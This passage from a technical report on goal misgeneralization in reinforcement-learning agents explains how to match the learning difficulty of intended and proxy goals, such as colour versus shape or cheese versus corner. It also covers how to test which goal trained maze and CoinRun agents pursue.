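Brown and Young (May 2026) tested many more combinations of colour and shape. Their mazes had 8×8 squares, and each square took up 16×16 pixels of the network's input, so shapes remained recognizable. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

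The first analysis covered the 108 agents trained on one goal or on two in sequence. The full set of 298 also included agents trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. For testing, Brown and Young added green and two unfamiliar shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair formed one test environment, in which every agent played 100 episodes.

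They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

If A leads by 100 points, the agent should choose it about 64% of the time, and if A leads by 400 points, about 91%. Brown and Young also give reaching neither object a score, which they set to zero, so the agent usually doesn't pursue an object with a negative score.

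These scores are useful only if an agent's choices are consistent. An agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses has no ranking for the scores to summarize. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each remaining pair. Excluding pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points, the predictions were correct 89.73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

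An agent's value for a feature is its average score over all the objects with that feature. Agents trained on a single goal generally valued shape above colour. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape instead.

The general pattern has an exception. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both targets were red, so whether an agent prefers colour or shape depends on the particular colour and shape.

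Each agent had only one seed, and the average for a shape comes from three single-goal agents. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training runs partly make up for this. But preferences varied so much between seeds in the 5×5 maze that the scores for any one agent are weak evidence.

### Using the fitted strengths to choose a pair

Brown and Young also fitted a model to all 298 agents, and it helps with choosing features to match. It treats an object's value as the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. A table K describes how much training on one feature raises the value of another. K_cc is the strength of colour c, K_ss is the strength of shape s, and K_cs is the effect that each has on the other.

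Suppose an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal with colour c and shape s. In the model, the values it learns for the two features are in the ratio

$$\text{colour}:\text{shape}=(K_{cc}+K_{cs}):(K_{ss}+K_{cs}).$$

K_cs appears on both sides, so the two values are equal exactly when K_cc = K_ss. An experimenter can therefore look for a colour and a shape with similar strengths.

| Training goal | Strength of colour | Strength of shape | Colour's share of the goal's value |
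|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross | 1.6 | 8.9 | 13% |
| Red cross | 4.5 | 8.9 | 33% |
| Blue plus | 4.8 | 6.1 | 45% |
| Red diamond | 4.5 | 3.5 | 56% |

The model reproduces the difference between the red cross and the red diamond. Of these goals, the blue plus and the red diamond are the best balanced, but neither is exactly balanced. The actual agent trained on a red diamond also favoured red more clearly than a 56% share would imply. These pairs are good candidates for calibration, but the fitted strengths can't replace calibration.

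Training on one feature can also change the value of a feature that was never part of the goal, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. In the fitted model, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers the value of rings. This affects any test that separates colour from shape, because each test object needs some other colour or shape in place of the goal's.

For example, an agent trained on a red diamond might have to choose between a red ring and a blue diamond. According to the model, the ring has 47% of the original goal's value and the blue diamond 42%, which is nearly a tie. If a red circle replaces the ring, the red object's value rises to 74%. The agent then seems to strongly prefer colour, although its training and its view of red haven't changed. An experimenter should therefore test with several substitute colours and shapes, or choose substitutes that training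 doesn't affect.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young attribute their result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. They cite earlier work on image classifiers, including *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which tested for the preference for shape that children show when they learn new words. But convolution alone doesn't determine whether an agent favours shape or colour. Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent favoured colour. The agents in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), which learned words in a simulated world through a convolutional vision network, also developed a bias towards colour when taught eight shape words and eight colour words.

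Image size explains only part of the difference. The original yellow line often shrank to a few pixels or disappeared, so its shape was hard to learn. But most agents in the 5×5 maze still preferred the yellow gem to the red line when both shapes were clearly visible.

The choice of colours also matters. Yellow and red share one channel but not the other, and evidence from the 5×5 maze suggests that this produced much of the apparent preference for colour. In Brown and Young's mazes, one of the three colours, black, matched the walls, which lowered the average for colour. In their fitted model, the four training shapes have an average strength of 6.2 and the three training colours 3.6. Excluding black raises the colour average to 4.7, which removes about 40% of the gap.

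The colour of the floor may decide which feature is easier to use, though this is conjecture. On a black floor, a red object and a green object have no channel in common. On a white floor, a red object is dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue object is dark in the red and green channels. An agent that reads only the green channel could then tell a cross from a ring but not red from blue, so it would generalize by shape. If Brown and Young's floor was white or pale, this could help explain their result. Repeating their experiment with a black floor and pale walls would test the idea, since colour should then matter more.

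The networks and the amount of training also differed. Langosco and colleagues trained a deeper network for 200 million steps, and Brown and Young trained a simpler one for 3 million steps per goal. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their effect on the order of colour and shape is unknown.

### Equally predictive cues in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. In a simple version, every image with label 1 might show a small red square and every image with label 2 a large blue triangle, so size, colour or shape alone would be enough to predict the label. They then tested the classifiers on images that mixed the cues, such as a small blue triangle, to see which cue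 the classifiers followed.

Three kinds of network, each trained from ten random initializations on drawings of simple shapes on a black background, relied almost entirely on colour. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant cue, and the order of the remaining cues didn't change.

Scimeca and colleagues also measured each cue's complexity separately by finding the smallest network of a given design that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 parameters weren't enough for orientation. Shape was as predictive as colour but needed a network about 15 times as large.

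In photographs of faces, the classifiers relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. None of these cues fully accounted for the classifiers' accuracy on images like those in training, which suggests that they also used a cue the researchers hadn't labelled. In a maze, such a cue could be an object's brightness or the number of pixels it covers.

An experimenter can roughly measure salience before any training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze an untrained image network and trained a single linear layer to read colour, shape or texture from its internal activity. Colour was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on images where two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order. The check takes little compute, so an experimenter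 can run it on dozens of colour-and-shape pairs and then calibrate only the most promising ones.

The standard conflict test for image classifiers combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, 2025) point out that the texture in these images also covers the background, which gives it a stronger signal than the shape. They removed one feature at a time instead. Earlier conflict tests had suggested that standard networks rely mainly on texture, but a standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture and only 28% when they disrupted local shape.

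Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the usual score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The score is the number of shape-based answers divided by the number based on either shape or texture, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They built a new set of images in which people and networks could recognize both cues more easily, and they measured sensitivity to each cue separately. The balance is still imperfect, since networks recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average.

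Both criticisms apply to mazes. If an agent chooses the red ring over the blue cross in 80% of the episodes where it reaches either, the experimenter also needs to know how often it reached neither. It also helps to show the training object in grey, then as a plain red disc, and record how far success falls each time. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a conflict test measures which of two cues dominates when they conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

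### Calibrating a colour against a shape

No published study appears to have matched a colour and a shape in complexity for a reinforcement-learning agent. Existing training times don't help much, because most of the agents trained with only one object in the maze. Such an agent can earn full reward by going to that object, without distinguishing colours or shapes. A calibration run needs a second object that the agent has to reject.

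A simple design uses two colours and two shapes. Type 1 mazes contain a red cross and a blue ring, and type 2 mazes contain a blue cross and a red ring. Reaching either object ends the episode.

| Run | Mazes | Rewarded object |
|---|---|---|
| Shape calibration | Half type 1, half type 2 | The cross |
| Colour calibration | Half type 1, half type 2 | The red object |
| Main training, α = 0 | Type 1 only | The red cross |
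| Preference test | Type 2 only | None (record the choice) |

The two calibration runs use the same pictures and distances, and an agent acting at random succeeds equally often in both. Only the reward rule differs, so any difference in learning time must come from how hard it is to use colour or shape.

1. **Check the picture that the network receives.** After any shrinking, the objects should cover about the same number of pixels. Neither should share a colour with the walls, the floor or the agent.
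2. **Keep both objects visible in every channel that distinguishes them.** On a black floor, replace pure red and pure blue with a reddish purple and a bluish purple. An agent that reads only the red channel then sees a bright object and a dim one, instead of one object and an empty floor.
3. **Calibrate and adjust.** Train several seeds on each rule. If colour is quicker to learn, make the two purples more alike. If shape is quicker, make them more different. Then repeat both calibrations.
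4. **Rotate the rewarded object.** Use each of the four objects as the training goal in a quarter of the runs, paired with the object that differs from it in both features. Suppose the network is simply attracted to crosses. When the goal is a red cross, this will look like a preference for shape, because the agent will choose the blue cross in the test. When the goal is a blue ring, the same choice will look like a preference for colour. Averaging over the four goals cancels the effect.
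5. **Swap which feature is intended.** This makes a difference only when α is above zero, so add a small share of type 2 mazes to the training, and reward the shape in one set of runs and the colour in another. If agents need a much higher α to learn one of these rules, the network favours the other feature even though both took equally long to learn in calibration.
6. **Repeat everything over many seeds.** Individual agents may read different channels or rely on different features, so the result should describe the whole group of agents.

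Suppose that, with pure red and blue, agents take 3.0 million steps to learn the shape rule and 1.1 million to learn the colour rule. Switching to two clearly different purples raises the figure for the colour rule to 1.8 million, and making the purples more similar raises it to 2.9 million. If the shape rule still takes about 3.0 million steps with these purples, the pair is ready for the main experiment.

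Agents may still prefer colour or shape after the two are matched, because no relabelling of the input turns a colour into a shape. The cheese and the dish have to tie because they have one channel each, and relabelling the channels swaps them. If agents trained on matched features still chose the red ring over the blue cross, and kept choosing by colour when the experimenter rotated the goals, the cause would have to be something other than how long each feature takes to learn on its own.

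## Checking the match across training time and network size

A calibration result applies only to the network and training length tested, unless the goals are symmetric, such as the cheese and the dish with one channel each. If two goals take equally long to learn in a medium-sized network, a smaller network may still never learn one of them. When one goal is slower to learn, a longer run may give it time to catch up.

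### What longer training changed

In the extended Cheese on a Dish runs, agents at α = 0.1% gradually recovered after 200 million steps, while those at lower α had gained little by 1,500 million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider the recovery consistent with their theorem, because longer training brings the agent's average reward closer to the best possible.

Agents trained at lower values of α may have gained so little because they saw too few distinguishing levels. At α = 0.01%, 1,500 million steps include only as many of these levels as 150 million steps at 0.1%, and agents at 0.1% were still misgeneralizing at 200 million. A comparison with α = 0.03% would be more informative, because 1,500 million steps at that value include as many distinguishing levels as 450 million at 0.1%. If agents at both values recovered after the same number of distinguishing levels, only that number would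 matter. If agents at 0.03% needed more, the ordinary levels in between would seem to be entrenching the dish goal.

These runs apparently kept the six dish channels of the main experiments, so they show how an agent's preference between mismatched goals changes during training. Nobody has published a similar extension for a matched pair. An experimenter who runs one should test copies of the agent saved at several points, since a preference at 200 million steps may have disappeared by 500 million.

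### How an early lead can last

One proposed reason for a lasting preference is gradient starvation, in which learning one feature quickly removes the error that the network needs to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

The effect is easiest to see in a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low probability on the correct label. Each example changes the network's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If p starts at 0.5 and one feature alone raises it to 0.99, then 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Every other feature now receives a fiftieth of its initial training signal.

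*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the network at the start, and z_j\* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, very wide network when two features have unequal strengths and the network's learning of them is linked.

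It also gives a small demonstration with two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the points were moved slightly to open a narrow straight gap, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, several standard forms of regularization, another optimizer and another network design all failed to restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large outputs restored it by keeping the network from becoming so confident in one feature that no error was left from which to learn the other.

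A reinforcement-learning agent learns from a different signal, which is roughly how much better or worse an episode went than the critic predicted. If the mouse always finds cheese by going to the corner, the critic learns to predict success and the signal shrinks. Starvation is therefore plausible in mazes, but the proofs and the demonstration concern classifiers.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much a small advantage could matter. Suppose the corner goal and the cheese goal each start with a strength of 0.001 and grow exponentially, at rates of 1.2 and 1.0 per million steps respectively. Learning stops when their combined strength reaches 1.

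- **Trained separately**, the corner goal takes 5.8 million steps and the cheese goal 6.9 million. The ratio is 1.2, which could pass the limit of 1.25 suggested earlier for calibration.
- **Trained together**, they use up the error after 5.5 million steps. The corner goal then has a strength of 0.75 and the cheese goal 0.25.

If both strengths start at one millionth instead, the ratio of separate training times is still 1.2, but the final split is about 91 to 9. With the original starting strengths, the separate training times would have to agree within about 7% to keep the split within 60 to 40. Even when the growth rates are equal, a goal that starts with twice the strength of the other keeps that advantage to the end. The limit of 1.25 may therefore be too loose for an experiment on preferences.

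### Goals learned one after the other

The closest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Brown and Young's agents, which were trained in two stages and stayed attracted to features of their first target. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses.

The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In the learning curves, reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but it did not drop for some agents whose new goal had a feature they already pursued. These agents had little error left from which to learn about the new feature, which may explain why crosses were valued less.

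Brown and Young's fitted model expresses this as an equation. Training on a goal raises its total value to a fixed level of 1/τ, where τ is a fitted constant. If the goal already has value v₀, training adds only

$$\frac{1}{\tau}-v_0,$$

which the goal's features divide according to their strengths. The table applies the published parameters to an agent that starts with no preferences and finishes learning each goal.

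| Training history | Final value of crosses | Final value of red |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.82 | 1.03 |

An earlier goal that shares red with the new one cuts the value of crosses by more than half, while an earlier goal that shares nothing barely changes it. This pattern matches the measured preferences and favours starvation over a general loss of the ability to learn, which Brown and Young also mention. A general loss should also have impaired learning of the red cross when the earlier goal was a blue diamond.

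Order still explains little of the overall variation. The study's measure of prediction error was 0.151 for the full model and 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages. A version that ignored the first stage altogether did much worse, at 0.204. An early goal clearly has a lasting effect, but these results don't show that the first goal usually prevails.

### When separate calibration misses interference

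Calibrating the two goals separately misses interference between them, which LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved can be decisive in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their two-layer network had to learn whether two inputs differed (XOR). A third input gave the answer directly in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining inputs were noise.

Early in training, the network's responses to the XOR rule and to the direct cue both grow exponentially, but the cue gets a much larger head start. The network's growing confidence in the cue then suppresses its response to the XOR rule. If examples where the cue contradicts the XOR rule are rare enough, accuracy on them approaches zero as the number of inputs grows, even after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR alone.

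The XOR rule and the cue are not matched, because a network trained on each one separately learns the cue faster. An experimenter who checked only that the network could learn each one alone within the planned training time would wrongly conclude that they match.

With a fixed share of contrary examples, the XOR rule can overtake the cue later. For an idealized single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar give the crossing time as

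$$\tau^*=\frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

Here w₀ is the neuron's initial response to the XOR rule, and time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, the crossing time is about 13 when λ is 10%, 59 when it is 1% and 404 when it is 0.1%, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The maze runs at low α show a similar pattern, although the formula comes from a much simpler problem.

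Features of similar difficulty can interfere too. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on rules that multiply several inputs, each +1 or −1. Rules with more inputs are harder to learn. They timed how long a network took to learn the correct rule alone, much like a calibration run, then added misleading rules of different complexity. Even a misleading rule almost as complex as the correct one slowed learning substantially. The networks still learned the correct rule perfectly when only 1% of examples contradicted the misleading one, but they also retained the misleading rule.

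An experimenter can adapt this design to the maze with two extra sets of runs:

1. Put the cheese in the corner in 95% of training levels and elsewhere in the rest. Reward only the cheese, and record how long the agent takes to reach it in 90% of levels where it lies elsewhere.
2. Use the same mixture of levels but reward only the corner, and record how long the agent takes to reach the corner in 90% of those same levels.
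3. Divide each time by the time from the matching calibration run.

Contrary levels are equally rare in both versions, so rarity alone should slow the learning of both goals by similar amounts. Suppose the cheese goal takes six times as long to learn as it did in calibration, while the corner goal takes only twice as long. Then the corner interferes with learning the cheese goal more than the cheese interferes with learning the corner goal, even if the two goals took equally long to learn separately.

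### How size can change relative difficulty

No published experiment appears to have followed Hubinger's suggestion to vary network capacity in a reinforcement-learning environment with matched goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one network design throughout, and so did Brown and Young, whose network had about 4.8 million parameters. The available evidence comes from supervised learning and language models.

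Capacity matters most when a network is barely large enough for one of the goals. In Scimeca and colleagues' image tests, for example, a network with 10,000 parameters would have been large enough for the colour rule but not the shape rule, so no amount of training would produce a match.

Larger networks do not necessarily treat features more evenly. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased towards the feature with the stronger signal, but they describe no similar trend for width. They also calculated, with some approximations, that an extremely wide two-layer network still favours the stronger of two equally predictive signals, so extra width may not remove the advantage of an easily visible goal.

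Evidence from language models suggests that increasing network size narrows the difficulty gap between some pairs of goals but not others. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) tested how well models of different sizes could state properties of optimization problems. Larger models did little better on the easiest properties, which small models already got right, clearly better on a more difficult group, and only a little better on properties that required structured computation. If one goal depended on an easy property and the other on a property from the middle group, the gap would shrink as models got larger. If one depended on a middle property and the other on a property that required structured computation, the gap could grow. These models answered prompts and did not learn the properties during the test, so the results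 are not direct evidence about training time.

Details of a network other than its size can also change the match. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes networks that could predict a number from either a handwritten digit or a band of colour. Networks with a stronger bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. The researchers varied this bias by changing the activation function and a multiplier that acts like rescaling the weights. Wider networks often start with smaller individual weights, so comparing widths may also mean comparing starting scales.

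### Calibrating at every size

The experimenter therefore needs a separate calibration for each network in the comparison.

1. **Change one dimension of size.** For example, multiply the number of channels in every layer by ¼, ½, 1 and 2, and leave the depth alone.
2. **Choose the learning rate separately for each width.** Use mazes where the cheese is in the corner, so that the choice doesn't favour either goal. Then keep that rate for both calibrations and the main run.
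3. **Calibrate both goals with new seeds.** Record the times to 25%, 50% and 90% success, and the number of seeds that never reach each mark.
4. **Set the length of the main run in two ways.** Train every network for the same number of steps, and also for the same multiple of its own calibration time, such as 20 times. A large network that learns quickly would otherwise get far more practice after mastering the task.
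5. **Report the gap beside each misgeneralization rate.** A convenient measure is log₂ of the cheese time divided by the corner time. Zero means equal times, and 1 means that the cheese takes twice as long.

Calibration takes little compute compared with the main experiment. Four widths, two goals, five seeds and three attempts at adjusting the environment would require 120 runs. At 3.5 million steps each, that is 420 million steps, about as many as two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main runs.

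The remaining gap will rarely be exactly zero, so the experimenter can estimate its effect by also training each network in one deliberately mismatched version. Suppose agents go to the corner in 50% of test levels when the gap is zero and in 88% when it is 1. The gap's weight k in the log-odds model used earlier is then about 2. A training-time ratio of 1.25 is a gap of 0.32, which would raise the rate from 50% to about 65% even if the agents had no other preference for the corner. A difference of that size between two networks would therefore be weak evidence that their preferences differ.

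### A size trend with no change in preference

In the following invented example, every network can learn to reach the corner, but the smallest can't learn to reach the cheese. Any network that can learn both goals learns them equally easily and is equally likely to pursue either. The experimenter trains ten seeds per goal at each width, then runs the main experiment with α = 0.

| Channels per layer | Seeds that learn the corner alone | Seeds that learn the cheese alone | Test levels where agents go to the corner |
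|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| 16 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 32 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| 64 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |

At 16 channels, 60% of agents can learn only the corner goal and always pursue it, while the other 40% divide evenly. The overall rate is

$$0.6\times100\%+0.4\times50\%=80\%.$$

The calibration columns show that preference played no part in the fall in the last column, because the agents never favoured the corner when they could learn both goals. Without those columns, the fall would suggest that larger networks have a weaker preference for simple goals. Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, the 8-channel result isn't goal misgeneralization, since those agents can't pursue the cheese.

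Only the two larger networks allow a fair test of preference. Dropping the failed seeds would not make the 16-channel test fair, because the experimenter knows which calibration runs failed but not which agents in the main experiment could have learned the cheese goal.

A flat misgeneralization rate could also hide changes that cancel out. As networks grow, the cheese might become relatively easier to learn while the networks' preference for simple goals strengthens.

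### Retuning the environment or keeping it fixed

When the gap changes with size, the experimenter can adjust the environment for each network until the goals match again. A small network might need larger cheese. This isolates preference, because each network then learns both goals equally fast. But the networks also receive different images, which could affect their choices. If a network is too small to learn one of the goals, adjusting the environment may not be enough.

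The alternative is to keep the environment fixed. This reflects practice, where developers don't redesign a task to make the intended goal and the proxy equally hard for a larger model. A developer needs this result to know whether a larger network will misgeneralize less on a given task. However, the result can't show why the misgeneralization rate changed, because it combines changes in ability with changes in preference.

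Running both versions separates the two. Take the small and large networks from the start of the report, which went to the corner in 90% and 50% of distinguishing mazes, and suppose that the fixed maze was matched only for the large one. The experimenter enlarges the cheese until the goals match for the small network too, then trains it again:

- If its rate falls to 50%, the gap in difficulty accounts for the whole difference between the networks.
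- If its rate stays at 90%, the small network prefers the corner for some other reason.
- If its rate falls to 75%, the gap accounts for about half of the difference, measured in log-odds.

The experimenter should also train the large network with the larger cheese, to check that the cheese isn't attractive simply because of its size. If the large network goes to the cheese much more often than it did with the original cheese, enlarging it has done more than help the small network learn the goal, and a different adjustment, such as moving the starting positions, may be safer.

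## Testing which goal the trained agents pursue

Once two goals match for a given network and length of training, the experimenter can train the agents, freeze their weights and see where they go in distinguishing levels. Counting trips to each target is not enough to identify an agent's goal, because the agent may miss the cheese if it can't find the way, if something else was closer, or if it learned a third goal that the experimenter didn't match. The experimenter should rule out these explanations in that order, since a choice between two targets reveals little about the agent's goal if it can't reach either.

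### Checking competence

The experimenter scores each agent on both goals in distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. As in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' competence check, the cheese reward in non-distinguishing levels shows whether an agent can navigate at all, and the proxy reward in distinguishing levels shows whether it still navigates when the two goals require different behavior.

In Cheese on a Dish, different kinds of agent would produce these patterns:

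| Agent | Objects together: reaches them | Objects apart: cheese first | Objects apart: dish first | Objects apart: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the cheese | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
| Pursues the dish | Usually | Rarely | Usually | Rarely |
| Goes to the nearer object | Usually | About half | About half | Rarely |
| Looks for both on one square | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |
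| Cannot navigate | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |

The agent that looks for both objects on one square would pass a competence check that used only training-like levels, so the check has to include levels where the objects are apart. Brown and Young allowed for this by recording three outcomes for each pair of objects: the agent reached one first, reached the other first, or reached neither within 200 steps.

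Some proxies are harder to score. For their version of the keys-and-chests maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Their distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many. With the same check, they also found that agents trained only on levels with many keys did not reach the usual high scores in levels with few keys, which the agents had never seen.

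Because a mouse in the corner maze can earn both scores, the experimenter should record which target it reaches first. The experimenter should exclude mazes where walls cut off either target or where the only route to one runs through the other.

Testing each object alone also helps. If an agent reaches a lone cheese in 95% of mazes but goes to the dish when both are present, it can find cheese, so it must prefer the dish. If it ignores a lone cheese, it may be unable to detect cheese or may not pursue it, and the brief retraining required by Shah and colleagues' definition can help to tell which.

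The experimenter should choose a passing standard, such as reaching one of the two objects in 90% of solvable levels, before looking at the agents' preferences. The results should report agents that fail separately. Leaving them out could bias the comparison if agents with one goal fail more often than agents with the other.

### Making the distances equal

A competent agent may still choose a target because it is closer. A simple model separates this effect from preference. For one agent, let p be the probability of going to the proxy, and let d_int and d_prox be the number of steps to the intended target and to the proxy. Then

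$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+c\,(d_{\text{int}}-d_{\text{prox}}).$$

Here c is the effect of each extra step, and a is the agent's preference when the distances are equal. Suppose a is zero and c is 0.4. If the cheese is five steps farther than the dish, the right-hand side is 2, and the agent goes to the dish 88% of the time despite having no preference between them.

The same agent would seem to prefer the cheese in a corner maze, because randomly placed cheese is usually closer than the corner. Random test mazes therefore understate how strongly agents prefer a corner.

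Placing both targets the same number of steps from the mouse removes the distance term. The straight-line distances should match too, since they helped predict the choices of the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. If the routes to the targets share a corridor, the remaining distances should also be equal where the routes divide.

The layout can still favour one target, for instance if the agent tends to go up before going right. With two objects, the experimenter can run every maze twice, swapping the objects' squares the second time. A fixed top-right corner can't swap places with the cheese, but the experimenter can reflect the whole maze across the diagonal from bottom left to top right, which swaps "up" and "right" while keeping the corner in place.

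In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an equal-distance test of this kind. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which received each grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grid had two equally short paths to the goal square. One path held a key that opened nothing, and taking it neither helped nor hindered the agent.

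The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs in otherwise identical grids without it. In another grid with a useless key, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The 67.3% figure comes from about 100 runs, so its 95% interval is roughly 58% to 77% if the runs are independent. That excludes 50%, but 50% may be the wrong baseline, because a model that tends to go up first would favour one path even without a key. The better baseline is how often the model took the same path in the control grids. In their main results, Arghal and colleagues instead report the overlap between paired routes, which averaged about 66%.

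They reflected and rotated their ordinary grids and found no significant change in performance. This makes a strong directional habit less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a model that always takes the same one of two equally short paths can still score perfectly.

The drop in success is weaker evidence, since it amounts to about four runs in 100. Even if those four were the only pairs of runs with different outcomes, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125.

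The study is a precedent for the layout of a test but not for a matched pair of goals. The model was not trained to treat the key and the goal square as equivalent, and a run that collected the key could still succeed. All the runs used one trained model, so they don't show how much preferences vary between training runs.

### Separating proxies that look alike

An agent that reliably goes to the proxy target may be pursuing something else in the same direction. Langosco and colleagues separated two such proxies in CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the end wall", by adding a permeable wall. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but theirs continued through it every time.

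The critic, which predicts future reward, instead gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues also compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The two can disagree because, as jbkjr and Langosco explain, the agent doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose its actions. The critic influences the policy only during training.

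A plausible reason for the difference is that the critic has to predict how soon the reward will arrive, so a landmark beside the coin is useful, while the policy only has to choose the next action. In CoinRun, moving right is nearly always a good choice, whether or not the wall is in view.

Later work supports this explanation. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared agents whose policy (the "actor") and critic shared one internal representation of the image with agents where each learned its own. In Procgen games, the separate actor representation held 23% more information about the agent's actions than the shared one, and 20% less about which training level the agent was in. The separate critic representation held 48% less information about the agent's actions and 35% more about the level. Langosco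 and colleagues' actor and critic shared most of their layers, so the mismatch arose even without full separation.

These findings complicate any claim to have matched the proxy goal to the intended one, because there may be more than one proxy. Suppose calibration runs take 3.0 million steps for the coin, 2.9 million for the wall and 0.8 million for "move right". An experimenter who thinks of the wall as the proxy will report a close match. If the policy then learns to move right, it has learned a goal that was almost four times as quick to learn as the coin, so the result is not evidence of how agents choose between equally difficult goals.

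A claim that two goals match in complexity should name both, and tests should show that the policy pursues one of them. The policy's proxy matters most because the policy determines what the agent does. The critic still affects which goal the policy learns, and Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic influences what data the agent collects. Calibration and main runs should therefore use the same actor and critic design.

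The permeable wall is also an imperfect test. In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent never learned what to do beyond that point. An agent that had been heading for the wall might continue through it because nothing had taught it to stop. A choice made earlier in the level would be more convincing evidence of the agent's goal. For example, the agent could start between a wall on its left and a long stretch of open ground on its right.

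Langosco and colleagues' mazes have a similar ambiguity. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so "go to the top-right corner" and "get far from the start" predict nearly the same path. Starting the mouse near the top right makes the predictions differ. If two candidate proxies still predict the same behaviour in every test, the experimenter should calibrate both and report that the tests could not distinguish them.

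### Agents that hold both goals

These tests can also show that no single goal explains an agent's behaviour. Mini and colleagues' maze network, for example, went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

The network's choices were partly predictable from distances in the maze. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of the mazes where the network faced a choice. A statistical model predicted 82.4% correctly using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. Dropping either of the other distances lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

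Mini and colleagues then changed the network's internal activity while it was choosing. To weaken the cheese's influence, they measured how the activity differed when the cheese was in the maze from when it was removed, and subtracted that difference. This substantially reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork across 100 mazes. To strengthen the corner's influence, they measured how the activity changed when the maze's open path reached farther into the top right, and added that difference. This made the network more likely to head for the corner. In example mazes, making both changes together produced both effects.

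The reverse changes, adding the cheese difference and subtracting the corner difference, did not make the network seek cheese more often or avoid the corner, respectively. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese without changing what it pursued. The experiment is good evidence that both the cheese and the corner influence the same network, but weaker evidence that the network contains two separate goals that researchers can switch on and off.

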